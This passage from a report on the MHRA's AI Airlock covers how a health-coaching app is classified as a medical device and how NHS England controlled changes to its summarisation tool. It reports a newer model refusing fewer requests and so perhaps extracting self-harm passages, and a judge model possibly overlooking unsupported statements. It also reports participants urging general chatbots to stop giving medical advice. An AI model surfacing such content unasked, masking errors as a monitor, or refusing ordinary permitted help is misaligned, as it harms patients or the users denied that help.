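For the MHRA's workshop on 5 February 2026, Numan described four versions of Nu, each using more information about the patient than the last. Numan had also built a prototype with invented patient data, but technical problems prevented a demonstration, so participants worked from written scenarios. The last column gives Numan's own expectations.

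| Version | Information used | Example of advice | Expected status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No personal health data | Plan tomorrow's meals | Not a device |
| 2 | Weight, steps, sleep and diet | Try a bedtime routine after a short night | Not a device |
| 3 | Also blood tests and blood pressure that a clinician has reviewed | Drink less because a liver test is mildly raised | Class I |
| 4 | Also long-term memory of the user's history | Choose a gentle workout because the user has mentioned high blood pressure | Class IIa |

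Participants readily accepted general coaching as a wellbeing service, but were much less certain when Nu explained a person's own blood results. Personalisation alone did not determine their view, though it mattered more when combined with clinical data. The surrounding service also affected their judgement. They saw a suggestion to walk 10,000 steps a day as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could count as medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

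A patient representative argued strongly for giving Nu this richer context. Other participants saw a danger in incomplete information, because some illnesses change what is normal for a patient. If Nu has the blood result but no record of the illness, its tailored advice could be more misleading than a general leaflet.

Long-term memory raises a separate problem because monitoring a disease is a medical purpose. A coach might store a user's iron results to suggest suitable recipes or to track a possible deficiency. The MHRA notes that personalisation and monitoring may have the same technical design but a different regulatory status. A coach with memory can also store medical information by accident. In its materials, Numan asks what would happen if Nu recorded an allergy from a conversation and the record later influenced a prescription.

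The company's own examples show how easily such a product can go beyond its intended purpose. Its sample advice for the fourth version includes the gentle workout for a user with high blood pressure. Yet in its list of risks, the company rates this behaviour as "very high" in severity, because it implies clinical judgement, and proposes that Aegis block it. Numan also wanted to know whether using Aegis to block messages before users see them would change its regulatory status, but the workshop ran out of time to discuss this.

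### Why participants gave little weight to disclaimers

According to the MHRA's workshop report, when participants discussed wording in the abstract, they treated it as a useful sign of a product's purpose. Verbs such as "diagnose", "assess" and "screen" suggested a medical purpose to them, as did words such as "disorder". They also advised against names like "Clinical Companion" for tools with no clinical role. Later in the day, when they considered complete products, they relied much more on what the product would do and how people would use it.

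Participants preferred technical limits, such as restricting answers to approved uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools. This makes sense because a disclaimer does not change the output. If a user asks Nu about a raised liver test and it explains the result and gives some advice, the user may well follow that advice even if the app also says that it is no substitute for a doctor.

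Participants recognised that users who find a regulated product's limits too restrictive may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that answers freely. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but most of those models' makers did not take part in the discussion, and the MHRA did not include this in its recommendations.

Numan also proposed replacing the usual prose statement of purpose with a structured list of components, including the data a product uses, the significance of the information it provides and its intended users. Participants thought this would help, but agreed that examples of a product's output would be more useful than refining the wording. Their emphasis on what a product does goes further than current law, which relies on the maker's claims.

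### Why "direct diagnosis" stayed undefined

Numan and TORTUS both needed to know what counts as direct diagnosis, the test that puts software in Class IIa. The existing definition is broader for products aimed at the public than for clinicians' tools, because an indicative diagnosis may be enough to meet it.

Participants tried to apply this to individual sentences. They considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction fits the definition poorly, because the second sentence is an indicative diagnosis and Nu's users are members of the public. The same problem affects Numan's third version, whose draft purpose statement allows "indicative" insights about conditions such as testosterone deficiency. Numan expects this version to be Class I, but it could be Class IIa under the existing definition.

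In another example, telling a user that her iron is low seems closer to reporting a result, while telling her that she has iron deficiency seems closer to diagnosing her. But if Nu adds that she should take supplements, the first message may affect her behaviour as much as the second. The MHRA therefore asks whether a model can provide a diagnosis without naming a disease, if its information influences a patient or clinician strongly and specifically enough.

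The workshop did not answer that question or set a threshold. Participants thought the answer depended on the data behind a message, the advice that came with it, the person reading it and the service around it. A list of forbidden phrases cannot account for all these factors.

### What the MHRA recommends

The programme report recommends that the MHRA update its guidance on when software qualifies as a medical device. The criteria could include how decisive and clinically specific an output is, who will use it and how likely it is to influence diagnosis or treatment. The agency should also make clear that keeping a product within its intended purpose is a duty throughout the product's life.

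The main recommendation for makers is to demonstrate a product's purpose with sample outputs and descriptions of how people will use it, rather than relying on wording or disclaimers alone. Makers should also review features in combination, because blood tests, memory and personalised advice may each seem low-risk when a company adds them one at a time. Approved Bodies should specify what evidence shows that a device still matches its stated purpose.

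The MHRA also suggests considering whether to publish purpose statements alongside device registrations. Its expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies these statements when a Class I device enters the market. For products outside device law, workshop participants proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which a maker would explain why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement, and it recommends only that everyone involved consider proportionate ways to oversee these products.

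None of the recommendations includes a limit on unsupported text. TORTUS calls for drift thresholds but does not propose any. The MHRA accepts that makers need more clarity about what effective monitoring involves and how to respond to the results.

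## Controlling changes to a device after release

A product built on a language model usually changes after release. Suppliers update the underlying model and eventually withdraw it, and the maker edits the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) when users report errors or clumsy wording. The maker may also add reference documents, adjust settings or rearrange the steps of the software. Any of these changes can affect every output. NHS England brought Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays, into the Airlock to find out whether a plan agreed in advance could control such changes.

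### When a change is significant

If a change is "significant", the maker may have to notify an Approved Body or put the device through a new assessment. According to the MHRA's programme report, makers struggle to apply this test consistently because it comes from old EU directives with dated guidance, and many turn to newer EU documents instead. Approved Bodies are also still settling their interpretations, so makers often have to ask about each case.

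At a workshop on 11 February 2026, the MHRA tried out a draft flowchart based on a device's intended purpose, the change to the product or model, and the likely effect. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same about giving a professional's tool to the public. They thought the size of the technical edit was a poor guide to whether a change was significant. Moving a decimal point on a screen is a trivial programming change that could mislead a doctor. Removing the step in which a clinician confirms the output of DeepX AI, a skin cancer triage tool, leaves the model untouched but may change the device's risk and even its class.

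Small changes can also add up. Suppose a maker accepts any prompt edit that lowers a completeness score by no more than one percentage point. Ten edits could lower the score by ten points, even though each one passed. The maker would see the decline by comparing each version with the one originally validated, as well as with its predecessor. Participants strongly agreed that makers should track cumulative change, but they could not say at what point a much-edited product becomes a new one.

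### How a plan would permit, block or reverse an update

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) sets out which changes a manufacturer may make to a device after release, within what limits and on what evidence. After an Approved Body has examined the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new assessment each time. Workshop participants agreed that a PCCP should not cover changes that alter the intended purpose or raise the risk class.

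Safe Summarisation's plan covers new models, prompt edits, additional reference material and changes to monitoring. If the supplier announced that it would withdraw the current model, NHS England would run the old and new versions on the same notes and compare their scores. The update could go ahead only if the new version met the agreed thresholds and a responsible person signed it off. It might first run in a "silent mode" that hides its output from users. If scores fell after release, the team could return to an earlier version or ask staff to write summaries by hand.

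Reversing an update may be difficult. A team cannot go back to a model that its supplier has withdrawn, and participants pointed out that hospitals may no longer have the staffing or routines for manual work. Participants wanted each plan to state when the maker would reverse a change, and they wanted any reversal for safety reasons to feed into post-market surveillance.

A PCCP depends on evidence from surveillance. In Safe Summarisation's plan, an update has to pass the same measures that NHS England monitors while the device is in use, so poor results can block a planned change. The 2024 amendments to device law require makers to plan their monitoring, report trends and correct problems, but the law does not specify what the maker of an AI device should measure, how often, or which signals matter. Participants thought that makers should not use a PCCP for any change they cannot adequately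 monitor.

### How Safe Summarisation writes and scores a summary

NHS England describes the tool in a case study published by the MHRA. The tool starts with all the notes staff wrote about a patient during a hospital stay. A language model first copies relevant quotes for each of four sections: what the patient reported, what staff observed, their assessment and the plan. Ordinary software checks that the quotes match the notes. The model then writes each section from the quotes, reviews its own work and lists points for the user to check. A clinician sees the summary beside the original notes and can accept each section, send it for editing or have someone rewrite it.

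The matching step can detect an invented quote, but it cannot detect when a summary misstates a genuine quote or when the model failed to copy an important passage.

NHS England used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an LLM judge to score the summaries. The judge scored groundedness, the share of a summary's sentences that the notes directly support, and completeness, the share of required points that the summary covers. However, the judge itself inferred which points were required. It also scored conciseness, readability and toxicity (abusive or threatening language).

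All the notes in these tests were synthetic. Clinicians who reviewed early batches found the notes too wordy, with unrealistic headings and no record that staff had ruled out warning symptoms. NHS England corrected these faults, but the tests did not involve clinicians working under time pressure.

### Replacing the model

The main test replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also wrote the original summaries, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. NHS England first compared the two models' designs and rated most differences as low-risk. It noted that the newer model refuses fewer requests and so might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older model had left out. It also expected the newer model to draw more evenly on a long list of quotes, whereas the older model might select more quotes from near the end.

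NHS England then ran both versions on two weeks of notes and compared their scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any score *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of summaries that scored *x* or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two models' shares:

*D* = max |*F*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) − *F*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*)|

If 40% of the old model's summaries and 65% of the new model's scored 0.8 or less for readability, the gap at that score would be 25 percentage points. With 100 independent summaries from each model, the largest gap at any score must reach about 19 points to be significant at the 95% level that NHS England used. With 1,000 from each, about six points would be enough. A large test can therefore flag a shift too small to matter to patients, so the MHRA wants makers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

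The table gives the results of this test alongside those of two prompt changes and a test of repeatability.

| Measure | New model | "Senior consultant" prompt | "Administrative assistant" prompt | 500 repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | Constant at 1.0 |
| Completeness | Better | Better | No significant change | Very wide spread |
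| Conciseness | Better | No significant change | No significant change | High average, long tail |
| Readability | Worse | No significant change | Better | High average, long tail |
| Toxicity | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | Constant at 0.0 |

The new model failed NHS England's own criteria, which required that no measure get significantly worse, because readability did. NHS England had also expected groundedness to improve significantly, which was probably unrealistic because the tool already scored the maximum in repeated runs.

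NHS England reasonably regards the result as a success for its monitoring, which detected a decline that nobody had predicted, but the result does not show that the update was safe to release. There were reasons to question the readability criterion. The newer model tended to include more information, and the judge's feedback described some sections as "packed together". The judge also scored readability for a non-clinical reader, although clinicians are among the tool's main users. A doctor might well prefer the fuller summary. But the plan offers little protection if a maker can dismiss a failed criterion after seeing the result, so the maker needs to choose the right reader and threshold before the test.

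Workshop participants thought that a PCCP could often cover prompt refinements, but usually not a switch to another version of a foundation model. NHS England did include such switches, and concluded that some may be manageable with clear thresholds and controls. The unexpected fall in readability supports the participants' caution, because it was not predicted from the comparison of the models' designs. But suppliers retire models on their own schedules, and if every replacement needs a full reassessment, a manufacturer may be left running an unsupported model.

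### Prompt edits and repeated runs

NHS England next tested two additions to the prompt. In the first, it instructed the model to write as a senior consultant, using accurate medical terms and being "concise but comprehensive". In the second, it instructed the model to write in everyday language, as an administrative assistant with no medical training. As expected, the consultant version was more complete and the assistant version more readable. NHS England had also predicted that the consultant version would become more concise, but it did not do so significantly.

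A few added sentences were therefore enough to shift the scores. In clinical text, even changing "likely" to "confirmed" can alter the meaning, so NHS England wants the same version control for prompts as for other updates. It also recommends changing only one kind of instruction at a time. If a developer rewrites the task and the safety limits together, nobody can tell which edit caused a new error.

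NHS England put the same set of notes through the summariser and judge 500 times to see how much scores vary when nothing changes. Completeness scores varied so widely that NHS England thought the measure was probably inadequate. The variation could have come from the summariser, the judge or both, because each run produced a new summary and a new judgement. Scoring one fixed summary 500 times would show how much came from the judge. Random variation tends to hide a difference rather than create one, so the new model's gain in completeness may still be real. But a plan for deciding whether to release an update needs a steadier measure.

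The constant groundedness score is also hard to interpret. NHS England takes it as a sign that the safeguards worked, but a judge that overlooked unsupported statements would produce the same result. Planting false statements in the summaries, as Philips did with radiology reports, would help show which explanation is right.

To measure completeness another way, NHS England worked with clinicians to write 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as whether the patient has any allergies. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the answers are in meaning. If the notes record an allergy and the summary omits it, the score for that question is zero. With this method, the judge no longer decides which facts are important, but the method cannot detect the loss of a fact that none of the questions covers.

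### The invented disease that monitoring missed

NHS England also tested whether its monitoring would detect a change in the patients' notes. It invented a condition, "disease X", and added it to the notes from the second half of a four-week period. A control chart, which plots scores over time and marks unusual movements, showed no sign of the new disease.

NHS England offers two explanations. The summariser may have inferred what it needed from the symptoms and surrounding text, in which case the summaries were still sound and the monitoring had no decline to find. Alternatively, the summariser and the judge may both have lacked information about the disease, so neither detected what was missing.

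For example, patients with a new disease might need to avoid a common painkiller. If the notes mention the painkiller without explaining the danger, the summariser may leave it out as a minor detail. A judge model that also lacked this information would not count the painkiller as a required point, so the summary could still score full marks. Using a different company's model as the judge might not help if its training data also predated the disease.

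To produce a detectable change, NHS England removed the symptoms and other clinical context from the affected patients' notes, leaving only direct references to disease X. Completeness scores then fell, but NHS England acknowledges that the decline was artificial because the model had less information. The result shows that the chart can respond to badly depleted notes, but it gives little evidence of whether monitoring would catch a real new disease.

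The proposed remedy was to give the model reference material on the disease. The case study's conclusions refer to a return to baseline after such a fix, but its detailed findings describe the fix only as a possible change. NHS England now considers it more effective to monitor incoming notes for unfamiliar content and collect user feedback quickly. Both can reveal problems that the summariser and its judge miss.

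### Human review as a safeguard that can weaken

User feedback depends on clinicians continuing to read the summaries carefully. Airlock participants warned that people check less as a product proves reliable. TORTUS, for example, had a precision of 0.989 in real use. When nearly everything in a note is supported, reviewers rarely find errors and have less reason to look for them.

NHS England planned to test for over-reliance but lacked the time and an established group of users. A related project recorded edit depth, the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. A rise may mean that the tool has got worse, and the project detected one model change this way. A fall may mean either that users are growing careless or that the summaries are improving. Shorter review times are ambiguous in the same way. Having a second clinician check a sample of accepted summaries would help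 distinguish the two, since missed errors would point to carelessness.

The standard the AI must meet is also uncertain. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. NHS England adds that summarising differs from transcribing because it requires judgement about what to include, and experienced clinicians often disagree about that.

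NHS England, citing the CREOLA study of consultation notes, puts AI's rate of invented statements at two to four times better than the human benchmark, with omissions at a similar level. But an average can hide the errors that matter most, and a model could lower its error rate per word just by writing more, so NHS England prefers to count critical errors per document. It did not manage to do this in the Airlock, where it tested neither the severity of errors nor bias between groups of patients. It also scored summaries as a whole, although it had read CREOLA as showing that errors cluster in the assessment and plan sections.

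### Why the 2026 regulations would not cover this plan

The MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on 8 May. They would formally recognise predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in the law of Great Britain for the first time. Latham & Watkins says an Approved Body would have to approve each plan, and the manufacturer would have to include it in the device's technical documentation. Changes would also need support from risk management and post-market data, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*.

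The regulations were still a draft in July 2026, according to the MHRA's updated programme report, which is the latest firm information on their status. In September the government proposed separate amendments to its Health Bill, partly to support a future licensing regime for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

As drafted, the PCCP provisions apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I devices. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device, so the Airlock's most detailed test of a PCCP for a language model involved a product that could not use them. NHS England could still follow its plan voluntarily, but no outside body would have to approve the thresholds or check that a failed update had been stopped. This could change if the tool moved to a higher class, and Hill Dickinson's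 *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) warns that the draft's new classification rules may change the class of some products.

### The National Commission and the third phase

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In its final report, published on 10 September 2026, the Commission concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the wider health system, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

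Two of its recommendations apply directly to language model products. One is staged authorisation for new AI models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates that learner drivers display. The other is continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). A staged approach could suit a tool like Safe Summarisation, because tests on synthetic data did not show how it performs on real notes. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

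Woodnewton, a research agency that independently evaluated the Airlock's second phase, found that participants were highly satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. Their most consistent concern was that the work should lead to clearer guidance and policy for the whole sector. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. The MHRA's recommendations include guidance on what a PCCP should contain and on when a change to an AI device is significant, taking cumulative change into account.

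The third phase, which opened for applications on the day of the government's response, focuses on post-market surveillance and oversight throughout a device's life. It has three years of government funding, and the MHRA plans longer tests than before. Academics and developers of related tools can apply as well as device makers, which could bring in people who build monitoring systems but don't sell devices.

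On 23 November the MHRA and NICE also launched an AI in Mental Health Airlock, which the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes as a regulatory sandbox. It will examine what evidence AI mental health products need, how to protect patients and how to evaluate new technologies, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026).
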